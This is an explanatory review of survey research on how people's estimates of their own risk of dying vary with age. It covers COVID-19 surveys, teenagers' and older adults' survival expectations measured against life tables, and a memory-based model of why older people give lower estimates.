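This difference in general pessimism can make estimates of personal risk fall with age even when everyone knows that the old are in more danger. Suppose a young woman thinks the virus kills 20 in 1,000 infected people under 40 and 100 in 1,000 over 70, while an old man thinks it kills 5 in 1,000 and 15 in 1,000. Both believe the old are at greater risk, but her estimate for her own age group is 20 in 1,000 and his is 15.

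General pessimism explains much of the age gradient in the opt-in survey, but not all of it. Stated personal risk fell by 1.14 deaths per 1,000 with each year of age, but by only 0.35 when Bordalo and colleagues compared people who had given the same average estimate for others. In this comparison, older people should have put their own risk much higher than younger people did, but they put it slightly lower. Older respondents apparently knew that age raises the risk but did not apply this fully to people like themselves.

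The difference between generations persisted in later surveys. Across all three surveys, Bordalo and colleagues found that older respondents gave lower estimates of the risk of dying, both for people like themselves and for others, and that the decline with age was steeper in the estimates for others. But age is a poor predictor of any one person's estimate. Age, health, income, local deaths and the other characteristics in the analysis together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in people's estimates of their own risk.

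#### The six-country data

After finding this pattern, Bordalo and colleagues looked for it in a survey by Belot and colleagues of people in China, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents had estimated what percentage of infected people die. Among the 1,054 Americans, the estimate fell by 0.20 percentage points for each year of age, or 10 points over 50 years. Among all 6,080 respondents, it fell by 0.11 points a year.

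The six-country survey is good evidence that young people were more pessimistic about the virus in general, and that this pattern isn't limited to American volunteers or to estimates given as counts out of 1,000. It is much weaker evidence that estimates of personal risk fell with age, because it asked about an average person, whose risk is the same whoever is answering. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old give different estimates of that risk, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has said that young people are at greater risk than old people.

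#### Knowing who is most at risk

Other surveys confirm that people knew the old were most at risk. *Use of Rapid Online Surveys to Assess People's Perceptions* found that early in 2020, 96 percent of American respondents and 98 percent of British respondents named older adults as a group most likely to die if infected. The figure was also 96 percent in a Chinese survey, *Knowledge About COVID-19 Among Adults in China*. But respondents in the first survey could choose several age groups, and 54 percent of the Americans and 39 percent of the Britons also chose children, which suggests that people could know the disease was dangerous for the old without knowing how little danger it posed to the young.

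The same surveys asked what percentage of infected people die. The median answer was 5 percent in the United States, 3 percent in Britain and 3.2 percent in China. Bordalo and colleagues found a median of 3.3 percent when they averaged Americans' estimates for different groups of people. These figures are several times the infection fatality rate but close to the case fatality rates of early 2020.

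People also seem to find it easier to describe who is at risk than to give a number. In Freeman and colleagues' British interviews, people rarely used numbers unless asked. Half of the 22 interviewees instead described the kind of person they considered high or low risk, for example by age or health.

### Estimates of who has died

Surveys can also test beliefs about age by asking how deaths divide among age groups. *Association of COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions With Household Isolation in the United States* (Ladapo, Rothwell and Ramirez, 2021) analysed an opt-in survey by Gallup and the investment company Franklin Templeton. In July and August 2020, about 15,000 Americans estimated the percentage of the country's COVID-19 deaths in each of six age groups. They attributed 43 percent of deaths to people under 55, but the true figure was 7 percent.

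The survey's format probably accounts for part of this error. Four of the six age groups were under 55, so someone who knew nothing and divided the deaths evenly would have given these groups 67 percent. The average answer of 43 percent is about 60 percent of the way from the truth to that even split, which is nearly the same shift toward the middle as in YouGov's survey of population shares. People might have given a lower figure for the under-55s if the survey had offered only two age groups, because an even split would then have been 50 percent.

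Taken at face value, the answers still imply that respondents thought the old were at greater risk. Roughly 70 percent of Americans are under 55. If they account for 43 percent of deaths, an older person is about three times as likely to die of COVID-19 as a younger one:

(57/30) ÷ (43/70) ≈ 3.

With the true share of 7 percent, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 31. These ratios are based on deaths among all residents, not just the infected, so they aren't directly comparable with those for personal risk. But here too, people got the direction of the age difference right and greatly underestimated its size.

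Respondents also greatly overestimated the severity of the disease. In November, they thought that 25 percent of patients in hospital with COVID-19 died, when about 12 percent did. In December, respondents thought that 34 percent of infected people needed hospital treatment, when about 5 percent did. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough implied fatality rate of 8.5 percent, assuming that everyone who died went to hospital first. Although the estimates come from different surveys, the result is close to the mean of 8.6 percent that Bordalo and colleagues obtained by asking about deaths directly.

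#### Healthy people and children

Most estimates are hard to compare with a benchmark because respondents' health is uncertain. Graso (2022), in *The new normal*, avoided this problem by asking people to estimate the chance that a generally healthy, fit person under 65 would die after catching COVID-19. The study surveyed 1,497 people in five samples, four in April 2021 and one in January 2022. They had volunteered through online work and research platforms or, in Australia and New Zealand, through social media.

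The median answer was about 5 percent, and the means of the five samples ranged from 9 to 17 percent. The benchmark was below 1 percent, which is cautious because even less healthy people had a risk below that at most ages under 65. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates that the infection fatality rate in England peaked in early 2021, at 0.04 percent for ages 25 to 44 and 0.71 percent for ages 55 to 64. By February 2023 the rate had fallen by more than 90 percent in every age group, so anyone who kept giving the same answer would have become steadily less accurate.

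Graso also asked what percentage of the people who had died were children and what percentage were healthy people aged 18 to 65. The median estimates were 5 percent and 29 percent, but both figures should be below 1 percent. In every sample, the mean estimate of the average age at death was between 60 and 67, while the true average was about 80.

Respondents answered the percentage questions on a slider whose zero point was labeled "extremely low; less than 1%". The correct answer to each of these questions was therefore at the bottom of the scale, where people could err only upward. This makes the means hard to interpret, but it cannot explain the median of 5 percent, because anyone who knew the answer could leave the slider at zero.

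The Australian and New Zealand sample (mean age 52) had the lowest median estimate of a healthy person's chance of dying, at 3 percent. The two youngest samples (mean age about 29) had medians of 4 and 6 percent. This fits the finding that young people are more pessimistic about others, though the samples also differed in country and recruitment method.

People still overestimated the chance of infection after the public health emergency ended. *COVID-19 risk perceptions after the end of the public health emergency* reports that in August and September 2023, many respondents gave a chance of infection far above the actual one-month chance of 2.72 percent.

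### Why the two American surveys disagree

The surveys differ in their dates, wording, response format, practice questions and panels. Both the mean and the median estimate fall with age in the opt-in survey, so the choice between them doesn't explain why the surveys disagree.

The surveys' results may differ because of when they were done. The Understanding America Study asked its question in March 2020, about two months before the first opt-in survey. Older people might have become less afraid as the pandemic went on, or younger people more afraid. Researchers can test this explanation because the study ran for 29 waves, the last in July 2021, according to its *Coronavirus in America ("COVID") Survey*.

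In *Association Between Risk Factors for Complications From COVID-19, Perceived Chances of Infection*, Schoeni, Wiemers and colleagues (2021) analysed the survey wave of 11 November to 9 December 2020, which overlapped with the last opt-in survey. On average, people aged 18 to 59 put their chance of dying if infected at 15.6 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for ages 60 to 69 and 25.6 percent for ages 70 and over. The researchers adjusted these figures for sex, race, education and number of medical conditions. Since older people have more medical conditions, adjusting for them probably made the rise with age look smaller than it was.

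The two age gradients therefore still ran in opposite directions at the end of 2020, so the date can't be the main reason they differ. In preliminary analyses, the November answers varied relatively little between the ages of 18 and 59, so Schoeni and colleagues combined everyone in that range. But by the Levin formula, a 59-year-old's risk is about 140 times an 18-year-old's.

People in the Understanding America Study took their health into account. Those with no listed medical conditions gave a mean estimate of 13.6 percent, and those with three or more gave 34.3 percent. It is unlikely that the opt-in survey's older respondents gave low estimates simply because they were healthier, since even the people with no conditions in the Understanding America Study gave an average almost four times as high.

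Asking about people very similar to the respondent instead of "you" could affect the answers. But it would have to cut older people's answers to about a seventh and young people's only to two-thirds, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

The Understanding America Study had people mark their chance of dying on a line from 0 to 100 percent, which is a less precise way to report a tiny risk than typing a count out of 1,000. This should raise young people's estimates more than old people's, making estimates rise less steeply with age. The response format should therefore have reduced the observed difference.

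Asking for a count out of 1,000 could have lowered older people's estimates if many of them typed a percentage by mistake. Someone who meant 20 percent and typed 20 would have recorded a risk of 2 percent. The practice questions made this mistake less likely, so it was probably not common enough to reverse the age gradient.

The opt-in survey's practice figures of 20 and 15 per 1,000 were close to the median answers of both the youngest and the oldest group. If respondents used these figures as starting points, young people would have overestimated their tiny risk and old people would have underestimated their larger one. This could almost eliminate the rise in estimates with age. It couldn't reverse the pattern by itself, but once the two groups' answers were close together, a small additional influence could determine which group's were higher.

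One survey used a probability-based panel and the other used an opt-in panel. Two other results suggest that the estimates depended on who the respondents were or on the format, as well as on their views about COVID-19.

The surveys' results also differ on education. In the Understanding America Study, Ciancio and colleagues found that people with a bachelor's degree put their chance of dying about 8 percentage points lower than people without one did, though the difference was smaller at older ages. In the opt-in survey, estimates rose slightly with education. The surveys took place within two months of each other, so it would be surprising if education had opposite effects on Americans' beliefs.

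Older respondents in the opt-in survey also gave lower estimates for death from causes other than COVID-19. Bordalo and colleagues asked how many of 1,000 people like the respondent would die of such causes within five years. With other characteristics held constant, the answer fell by 0.56 people for each additional year of the respondent's age, although the real risk of death rises steeply with age. Estimates of the risk of a heart attack or cancer did not change with age.

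Bordalo and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had made the young think about death and disease in general. Among people with the same beliefs about COVID-19, respondents who were 50 years older gave estimates for other causes of death that were only about 2 percentage points higher. The result would be explained equally well if people generally find these questions difficult to answer.

The panel could matter if young volunteers answered carelessly. Careless answers alone are not enough, because young people's mean was lower in the opt-in survey than in the Understanding America Study, but they could contribute if something else lowered everyone's answers. For example, if the opt-in survey's format cut all answers to a sixth, means of 12 percent for the young and 24 percent for the old would become 2 and 4 percent. If one in eight young people then carelessly answered 50 percent, the young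 mean would be 8 percent, as in the survey. But this would have little effect on the median, so it doesn't explain why the typical young person also gave a higher figure than the typical old one.

The effects of the panel and the questionnaire are hard to separate, since neither survey asked the same kind of sample both versions of the question. Together they can change the results a great deal. Another panel survey, by Northwestern and Ohio State universities, found in December 2020 that Americans put their chance of dying if infected at almost one in three, according to India TV's *Americans less afraid of dying from COVID-19*. That is well above the average in either of the other surveys at about the same time.

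### Personal risk in other countries

Surveys elsewhere mostly agree with the Understanding America Study that people's estimates of their own danger once infected rise with age.

The closest comparison in percentages comes from Austria. *The coronavirus pandemic* compared people's estimates of their chance of a life-threatening illness from the virus in the next 12 months with the share of infected people who needed intensive care. That share was 0.10 percent for people in their twenties and 5.52 percent for those aged 70 and over. The younger group overestimated it about 97-fold and the older group about threefold, so their estimates must have been roughly 10 and 17 percent. The older group's estimate was therefore about 1.7 times the younger group's, close to the factor of 2 in the Understanding America Study, while the share who needed intensive care was about 55 times as high in the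 older group.

Respondents probably exaggerated their risk by more than this comparison suggests. They estimated their chance of falling seriously ill within a year, which accounts for the possibility that they would never be infected, while the benchmark applied only to people already infected.

Other surveys used ratings or categories, which can show whether perceived risk rises with age but not whether it rises as steeply as the actual risk. In *Risk perception, but also political orientation, modulate behavioral response to COVID-19*, the expected severity of an infection rose steadily across age groups. *Perceived risk of infection and death from COVID-19 among community members* surveyed people in low- and middle-income countries. Compared with people under 20, those over 51 had 2.7 times the odds of seeing themselves as at risk of dying if infected, though this estimate is imprecise,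 with a plausible range from 1.2 to 6.

*Risk Perception in a Real-World Situation (COVID-19)* found that, among adults aged 18 to 87, those over 70 rated the disease as more severe than adults under 60 did, but rated their own vulnerability to it lower than adults under 50 did. Similarly, in the Understanding America Study, the average stated chance of catching the virus fell from 24 percent for people in their twenties to 17 percent for those aged 70 and over, while the stated chance of dying if infected doubled, the USC Schaeffer Center reports. A badly worded question that mixes the chance of infection with the chance of dying if infected can therefore make estimates appear to rise or fall with age. Such mixing can't explain the results of the opt-in survey, which asked about infection and death separately and found that both estimates fell with age.

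Freeman and colleagues, who also used a commercial panel, found a rank correlation of 0.4 between rated and calculated risk in Britain. Paid online respondents can therefore rank themselves in roughly the right order. However, a careless answer from a young person can distort the results less on a scale from 1 to 9 than in a count out of 1,000.

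## Survival expectations from adolescence to old age

Questions about dying from any cause are better suited to testing whether young people exaggerate their risk more than old people outside a pandemic, which the two American surveys of 2020 cannot show. Most of the answers predate COVID-19, and life tables provide a firm benchmark. The pattern is similar to the one in the 2020 surveys, with American teenagers and young adults overstating their chance of dying in the next few years by large factors. People in late middle age are about right on average, and the oldest tend to be too optimistic.

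### Teenagers' estimates

In the mid-1990s, the economist Charles Manski wanted a new American survey, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, to ask teenagers for the percent chance of important events in their lives. The survey's directors thought young people could only give answers such as "very likely". As Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2017) recount in *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations*, psychologists tested draft questions on teenagers until the wording was clear. In 1997, interviewers put the percentage questions to a representative sample of about 3,500 Americans aged 15 and 16. Fischhoff and colleagues published the first results in *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (2000).

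On average, the teenagers put their chance of dying within a year from any cause, including crime, illness and accidents, at 18.7 percent. Only about 0.1 percent died in that time, so the mean estimate was almost 190 times too high. Their mean estimate of the chance of dying before age 20 was 20.3 percent, but about 0.5 percent died. The median estimates were about 10 percent, which is 100 times too high for one year and 20 times too high for the period before age 20.

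The teenagers paid little attention to the length of the period. They were 16 on average, so the question about dying before 20 covered about four years, yet the mean answer was less than 2 points higher than for the shorter period. Among those who gave different answers to the two questions, a third gave the higher chance for the shorter period, which is impossible.

Unusually many teenagers answered 50 percent, many of them probably to mean that they didn't know. These answers raised the mean but don't explain the whole error. If everyone else had correctly answered 0.1 percent, 37 percent of the teenagers would have had to answer 50 percent to produce a mean of 18.7 percent, and the median would have been 0.1 percent. The most common answers were in fact 5 and 10 percent, according to Mind Hacks' *Teenagers* (2010), a blog post on a later analysis by Fischhoff and colleagues.

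The instructions may have encouraged answers of that size. Interviewers said that a "possible but unlikely" event might have a 3 percent or 15 percent chance, and their only smaller example was zero, for impossible events. A teenager who followed this advice would have overstated the risk of dying within a year at least 30-fold.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2012) shows that just before the question about dying, teenagers estimated their chances of getting seriously drunk, being the victim of a violent crime and being arrested. Mind Hacks reports that teenagers who expected to experience more crime gave much higher chances of dying, while past violence and health problems made little or no difference. Some of that link may exist because the earlier questions had just made them think about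 crime.

#### What the same teenagers predicted well

The survey followed the teenagers, so Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff could compare their answers about other events with what happened to them.

| Event | Mean stated chance | Share who experienced it | Ratio error | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma by age 20 | 94.5% | 92.0% | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| In school a year later | 92.5% | 79.6% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
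| Pregnant within a year (girls) | 8.9% | 20.1% | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Parent by age 20 (boys) | 19.1% | 13.4% | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| Arrested within a year | 10.3% | 8.2% | 1.3 | 0.41 |
| In jail or prison by age 20 | 5.4% | 2.8% | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| Dead within a year | 18.7% | 0.1% | 187 | Not significant |
| Dead by age 20 | 20.3% | 0.5% | 41 | Not significant |

The answers about jail are the most useful comparison, because going to jail was also unlikely. On average, the teenagers thought they were almost four times as likely to die by 20 as to spend time in jail, but jail was actually about six times as likely as death. Compression based only on the true probability cannot explain this, because it would still give the rarer event the lower estimate.

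A fixed group of careless respondents can't explain the high mean for dying either. If some teenagers had answered 50 to every question, they could have made up at most 11 percent of the sample, because a larger group would have pushed the mean for jail above 5.4 percent. They would have added only about 5 points to the mean for dying. Teenagers may be more likely to say "fifty-fifty" about dying because those who have never been in trouble have a good reason to rule out jail, but no similar reason to rule out an accident.

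Whether an answer in the table counts as an overestimate or an underestimate can depend on the benchmark. Girls seem to have underestimated their chance of pregnancy by more than half, but *Perceptions of Risk and Vulnerability* (Millstein and Halpern-Felsher, 2001) gives a national rate of less than 6 percent a year, which would make the same answer an overestimate. Only 844 girls answered that question, compared with 1,368 who gave their chance of becoming a parent by 20, so the question may have gone only to girls at higher risk. No plausible benchmark makes a similar difference for dying. Millstein and Halpern-Felsher put the chance at 0.08 percent a year, slightly below the rate in the survey.

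#### Whether teenagers believe it

Teenagers seem to feel more vulnerable than their reputation for recklessness suggests. Millstein and Halpern-Felsher asked seventh and ninth graders, roughly 12 to 15 years old, to imagine a tornado striking while they were at a picnic. Thirty-six percent said they would be very worried about dying, and another 22 percent said they would be somewhat worried. Younger adolescents also felt more vulnerable than adults to illness from alcohol and to sexually transmitted disease.

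But they probably didn't really think they had a one in five chance of dying before 20. Someone who did, and who expected the risk to continue at the same rate, would put their chance of reaching 30 at only about 45 percent. In surveys of 4,201 Americans aged 14 to 22 between 2002 and 2005, only 6.7 percent expected to die before 30, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many youth expect to die early, new APPC study finds*. Even that is high, since a 25-year-old's chance of dying within ten years is about 1.2 percent. Still, young people seem much less pessimistic when they don't have to give a percentage.

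### Adults from 28 to 78

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, found that young adults underestimate their chance of survival and old adults overestimate it. Their survey covered nearly 5,000 Americans aged exactly 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78, which avoided people close to a milestone age such as 40. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to give their chance of living at least another one, two, five or ten years. Most answered for one randomly assigned period, and a fifth answered for all four.

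A 2015 version by Heimer and colleagues gives two examples, which look rather different when converted into chances of dying:

| | Man aged 28, next 5 years | Person aged 68, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of survival | 92.8% | 82.4% |
| Chance of survival in life table | 99.4% | 71.4% |
| Stated chance of dying | 7.2% | 17.6% |
| Chance of dying in life table | 0.6% | 28.6% |
| Ratio error | 12 | 0.6 |
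| Point error | +6.6 | −11 |

The young man's stated chance of survival is 7 percent below the true figure, but his stated chance of dying is 12 times too high. The 68-year-old's estimate is further off in percentage points.

Careless answers of 50 percent could explain why young men underestimate their chance of survival, but not why older people overestimate theirs. If 13 percent of 28-year-old men had answered 50 percent and the rest had been exactly right, the mean answer would have been about 92.8 percent. At 68, the true chance of survival is also above 50 percent, so such answers would have made the group look more pessimistic.

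Heimer and colleagues asked about living because questions about dying tend to produce gloomier answers. This wording could explain some of the optimism at 68. Young adults were pessimistic despite the wording, and their answers aren't strictly comparable with those of the teenagers, who gave their chance of dying.

Older respondents might also have been right about themselves, if the survey reached unusually healthy people. Jeong, Owadally and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective survival beliefs and the life-cycle model*, describe a method that helps to judge this. It treats people as if they believed that their death rate at every age was some multiple m of the true rate. Over any period,

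stated survival = (true survival)^m.

For the 68-year-olds, 0.824 = 0.714^m, so m is about 0.57. Their answers would be correct if their death rate were 43 percent below average. Good health alone probably wouldn't lower it that much. In the National Cancer Institute's figures, 60-year-old White men who had never smoked had a ten-year risk of death only a third below the average for all White men that age.

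However, in another draft, Heimer and colleagues report that men of 68 overestimated their ten-year survival by about 5 points, not 11. That would make m about 0.8, and a healthy sample could easily explain the difference. The evidence for exaggeration at 28 is therefore much stronger than for optimism at 68.

### Age and the length of the period

The 28-year-old and the 68-year-old differ in age, and their answers cover different periods. Both differences change the true probability. The next table uses the 2024 life table to show the ratio error of someone who answers "10 percent" at every age and for every period.

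| Age | Period | True chance of dying | Ratio error of a 10 percent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 year | 0.094% | 106 |
| 25 | 10 years | 1.2% | 8 |
| 45 | 1 year | 0.28% | 36 |
| 45 | 10 years | 3.8% | 2.6 |
| 75 | 10 years | 37.5% | 0.27 |

Someone who gave the same estimate of their chance of survival at every age would seem extremely pessimistic at 25 and very optimistic at 75. Asking 25-year-olds about the next ten years instead of the next year would also appear to remove most of their pessimism.

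Real respondents come close to this for short periods. In Heimer and colleagues' draft, people aged 28 to 38 overestimate their chance of dying within the next year by a factor of about 50, compared with 12 for the 28-year-old man's next five years. If young adults believed that their death rate was 12 times the true one, the error would be about 12 for either period. At age 28, a factor of 50 means a stated chance of dying within a year of about 6 percent, barely below the 7.2 percent for five years.

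The length of the period also affects survival estimates among people of similar age. The draft cites a survey in which engineering graduate students underestimated their chance of surviving short periods and overestimated it for long ones. They presumably understood percentages, so poor number skills are unlikely to fully explain the errors.

Age also seems to have its own effect. On average, men of 38 underestimated their chance of surviving one more year by over 10 percentage points, according to the draft, though elsewhere it gives 7 points as the largest such error among the young. Men of 68 were about right, apart from their ten-year forecasts. A ten-year risk of 28.6 percent works out at about 3.3 percent a year, and the first year's risk must be lower because death rates rise with age. So the older men apparently gave themselves at most a 3 percent chance of dying within the year,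 while the younger men gave themselves at least 7 percent, and compression alone cannot make the younger men's estimate higher than the older men's.

This result resembles that of Bordalo and colleagues' COVID-19 surveys, in which pessimism fell with age. But both projects recruited respondents through Qualtrics, so if its younger volunteers answer more carelessly than its older ones, both would overstate pessimism among the young.

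#### Evidence without percentages

Asking people how long they expect to live avoids some of these problems. In Heimer and colleagues' survey, men and women of 58 or younger expected to die earlier than the life table predicted, 68-year-olds were about right, and 78-year-olds expected to live longer than it predicted. Younger people's errors were small, though. The average 28-year-old woman expected to live to 84, only two years less than the projection. By contrast, the men's estimate of a 7.2 percent chance of dying within five years implies that half of them would be dead by about 74, even if the danger never increased with age.

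Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2019 Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of American families sponsored by the Federal Reserve. Its 5,777 respondents were 53 years old on average and expected to live to 85 on average. Younger people were too pessimistic and older people too optimistic. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on the pandemic, on asking for percentages or on one company's volunteers. Some of the optimism in old age could still come from the question format, because a 78-year-old cannot expect to die before 78 but can give any age up to the survey's limit of 150.

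The choice of question also affects what economists conclude from the answers. Heimer and colleagues put people's stated survival chances into a model of lifetime saving and calculated that these beliefs lead the young to save 26 percent less than they would with accurate beliefs. Jeong and colleagues based their model on expected age at death and found fairly small effects. The models differ in other ways, but an error of a few years in life expectancy should matter less than believing that death in the next few years is many times more likely than it is.

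### Survival questions after the age of 50

The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey run by the University of Michigan, has asked older adults since the early 1990s to estimate their chance of living to 75 or 85. Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff report that the answers are, on average, close to the life table. Critics of the teenagers' implausible answers pointed to these realistic ones and got all the expectation questions dropped from the next few rounds of the youth survey.

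The contrast may be due more to the probabilities involved than to teenagers themselves. If a teenager and an adult in their fifties both compress their answers linearly, with a weight of 0.3 on 50 percent, the teenager with a 0.1 percent chance of dying says 15 percent, which is 150 times too high. The adult with a 70 percent chance of reaching 75 says 64 percent, which most researchers would call accurate.

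The same compression would turn pessimism into optimism in old age. If an old person's true chance of reaching the target age is 20 percent, they would answer 29 percent. Analyses of the Health and Retirement Study, including one by Elder (2013), do find that people underestimate their survival at younger ages and overestimate it at older ones. Wu and colleagues (2015) surveyed people aged 50 and over and modelled pessimism as depending on both the respondent's age and the target age. Because the target age usually rises as people get older, a graph of errors by respondent age alone mixes the effects of both ages.

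Jeong and colleagues cite similar findings from the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing and the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. The word "young" can be misleading in this research, because the British study they cite, by O'Dea and Sturrock (2021), used only respondents aged 60 and over. That study can show how estimates change during old age, but not whether people in their twenties are pessimistic.

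Optimism in later life isn't universal either. Malawians aged 45 and over gave themselves only about an even chance of surviving five years, and adults there generally overestimate their risk of dying. Many had probably seen relatives and neighbours die young during the HIV epidemic. They also used beans to show how likely they thought they were to survive, so experience, the response format or both could explain why their answers differed from Americans'.

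### Whether the answers predict who dies

Although the teenagers overestimated their chance of dying, those who went on to die could still have given higher estimates than the others. The estimates had no significant correlation with death, but only about 3 of the 3,165 teenagers in the comparison died within the year, a rate of 0.1 percent, and about 16 died by the age of 20. With so few deaths, even excellent predictions could have failed to reach statistical significance.

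A longer study, the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent to Adult Health (Add Health), provides a better test. In 1994 and 1995, American teenagers in the study rated their chance of living to 35 on a scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Their answers were not significantly related to death from any cause over the next six years, according to *Teens who believe they'll die young are more likely to engage in risky behavior* (Medical Xpress, 2009).

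Graham, Hummer and Halpern have since followed 18,923 of the participants until the end of 2021, when they were around 40. Add Health's *Adolescents' Survival Expectations and Premature Mortality* (2025) summarizes the results. Teenagers who had given themselves a 50 percent chance or less of reaching 35 were more likely to have died than those who had been almost certain, after adjustment for sex and race. Also adjusting for social and economic position, health, risky behaviour and exposure to violence weakened the link. In separate analyses, the link was strong among girls but absent among boys.

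The answers may still have been informative, even though the link weakened after these adjustments. A girl who expects to die young because she is ill and lives in a violent neighbourhood has correctly recognised that her risk is higher than other girls', even if a researcher who knew those facts would learn nothing more from her answer. Her expectation could also contribute to an early death, because someone who doesn't expect to reach 35 has less reason to protect her health. *Adolescent Expectations of Early Death Predict Adult Risk Behaviors* (Nguyen, Villaveces and colleagues, 2012) used the same question to study later substance use and suicide attempts.

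#### Older adults

Older adults provide a much clearer test of survival expectations because death is more common among them. Hurd and McGarry showed in 1995 that expectations reported in the Health and Retirement Study varied sensibly with smoking, drinking and health. In 2002 they showed that people who gave themselves better chances of survival were more likely to survive. According to Braykov's review of this research in *Do Teenagers Exhibit Rational Expectations Regarding Mortality, Fertility and Education Outcomes?* (2010), these expectations predicted survival even after Hurd and McGarry controlled for changes in health. Respondents therefore seem to know something about their chances of survival that the survey's other questions don't measure.

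People also revise their answers when their circumstances change. Smith and colleagues (2001) followed respondents aged 51 to 61 over two years, and those who developed a smoking-related disease lowered their estimated chance of reaching 75. Heavy smokers didn't lower theirs enough to match their increased risk. Hurd and McGarry found that answers also changed after the death of a relative, even one with no genetic connection to the respondent, though such a death is little evidence about the respondent's own health.

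Khwaja and colleagues (2007) compared the answers with deaths over the following ten years. The average answer was accurate, but smokers were too pessimistic and people who had never smoked were too optimistic. Even the focal answers were informative, since people who gave themselves no chance of survival had a higher risk of dying.

People's estimates of their survival reflect education less accurately. Better-educated people generally live longer, but *Subjective life expectancy and actual mortality*, a ten-year study of older workers, found that better-educated workers tended to underestimate their survival. If people don't allow for an advantage they have, their estimates will differ by less than their true risks do.

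#### The right order at the wrong level

Answers can predict death despite being wrong because a distortion that affects everyone leaves people in the same order. Suppose a survey asks 60-year-olds for their chance of dying within ten years and then follows them, with these invented results:

| Stated chance of dying | Share who died |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 30% |

Every group overestimated its risk by a factor of two or more, but higher estimates still went with higher risks. A researcher could read "40 percent" from a similar 60-year-old as a risk of about 16 percent. The same correction would not work for a 25-year-old, whose "40 percent" might correspond to a risk well below 1 percent.

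For the same reason, the success of these predictions among people over 50 doesn't show that answers are comparable across ages. If men of 38 put their chance of dying in the next year at 7 percent on average and men of 68 put theirs at 3 percent, sicker men could still give higher answers than healthier men of their own age. But researchers who combined the two groups without adjusting for age could find that people who give higher answers are less likely to die.

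## Memory as an explanation of the age difference

When people estimate how likely COVID-19 is to kill someone, they may draw on whatever comes to mind, including unrelated illnesses and hardships. Bordalo and colleagues modeled this process to explain why older Americans in their surveys gave lower estimates than younger ones. In the model, older people have so many other memories that they recall COVID-19 deaths less often, which makes such a death harder for them to imagine.

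Nicola Gennaioli, one of the economists, had earlier suggested in Bocconi University's *The Young Experience COVID as a Major Risk* that the outbreak struck young people as new because acute health risks are rare for them. The later model puts more weight on what older people remember.

### From memories to an estimate

The model starts with a person's experiences, which include events in their own life, in the lives of people they know, and in the news. Each experience e has a similarity S(e), between 0 and 1, to the event whose probability the person is estimating. Similarity increases with the number of features the two share, so a death from pneumonia is more similar to a COVID-19 death than a homicide is. Recent experiences are also more similar, because they happened in circumstances more like today's.

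The chance of recalling an experience is its share of the total similarity of everything in memory:

r(e) = S(e) ÷ ΣS(u),

where Σ means adding up over all of the person's experiences u. Since these chances have to add up to 1, each extra memory makes all the others less likely to come to mind. Psychologists call this interference. One dissimilar memory interferes very little, but hundreds of them can crowd out the relevant ones.

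The person then uses the recalled experience to imagine, or simulate, a death from COVID-19. This succeeds with probability σ(e), which is higher for more similar experiences. Someone who remembers a relative on a ventilator can probably picture a COVID-19 death more easily than someone who remembers losing a job. The estimate from memory is the average chance of success:

memory estimate = Σ r(e) × σ(e).

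People may also recall a statistic from the news or from experts. If π is that statistic, which the model assumes is correct, and θ is the chance that a person relies on experience instead, the average answer of people with the same memories is

stated probability = (1 − θ) × π + θ × memory estimate.

Bordalo and colleagues used the same equations in their 2022 working paper but applied them only to COVID-19. In the published article, they extended the equations to any event and added an experiment on cyberattacks.

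In the model, people overestimate small risks because they can imagine a COVID-19 death by remembering things that were not COVID-19 deaths, such as a crowded intensive care unit. In a simple version, each such memory has the same chance of leading someone to imagine a death, say 2 percent. People then overestimate any true risk below 2 percent and underestimate risks that are far enough above it. The more of these unrelated memories people have, the closer to 2 percent a risk can be and still be underestimated. If an old person has more of them than a young person, the old person could therefore underestimate a risk that the young person overestimates.

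### An example with two people

Suppose Clara is 25 and David is 75. Each has ten COVID-like memories, mostly from the news, with a similarity of 1. Each of these memories leads to an imagined death 20 percent of the time. Clara also has 50 other memories and David has 400, all with a similarity of 0.1, and these never lead to an imagined death.

The total similarity of Clara's memories is 10 × 1 + 50 × 0.1 = 15, so she recalls a COVID-like memory 10 times in 15. Her memory estimate is 10/15 × 20 percent, or about 13 percent. David's total is 10 + 40 = 50, so his estimate is 10/50 × 20 percent, or 4 percent.

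| | Clara, 25 | David, 75 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-like memories | 10 | 10 |
| Other memories | 50 | 400 |
| Chance of recalling a COVID-like memory | 67% | 20% |
| Memory estimate | 13.3% | 4% |
| Average answer if half based on a known statistic of 1% | 7.2% | 2.5% |

Clara and David have seen the same news and know the same statistic, but her answer is almost three times his.

Now suppose Clara and David each have a neighbour who dies of COVID-19, and that this memory has a similarity of 1 and always leads to an imagined death. Clara's memory estimate increases from 13.3 to 18.8 percent, while David's increases only from 4 to 5.9 percent. Older people should therefore react less to any single experience, a prediction researchers can test.

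An experience raises a person's estimate only if it leads them to imagine a death more often than their existing memories do on average. An experience that does so 8 percent of the time would slightly lower Clara's estimate and slightly raise David's. Bordalo and colleagues accept that the model cannot predict whether a given experience will make someone more or less pessimistic unless that person's other memories are known. It predicts only that similar experiences will raise estimates more than dissimilar ones.

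The example also depends on old memories staying strong. If 350 of David's 400 other memories had faded to a similarity of 0.02, his memory estimate would be 9 percent instead of 4. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation works only if older people, despite forgetting, still have more non-COVID memories than the young.

### Tests in the COVID-19 surveys

After the first survey, Bordalo and colleagues suspected that life experience might explain the age pattern, so they added questions about respondents' experiences to the next two surveys. They examined how the experiences of 2,953 respondents related to their estimates of deaths among infected Americans in general, holding other characteristics constant.

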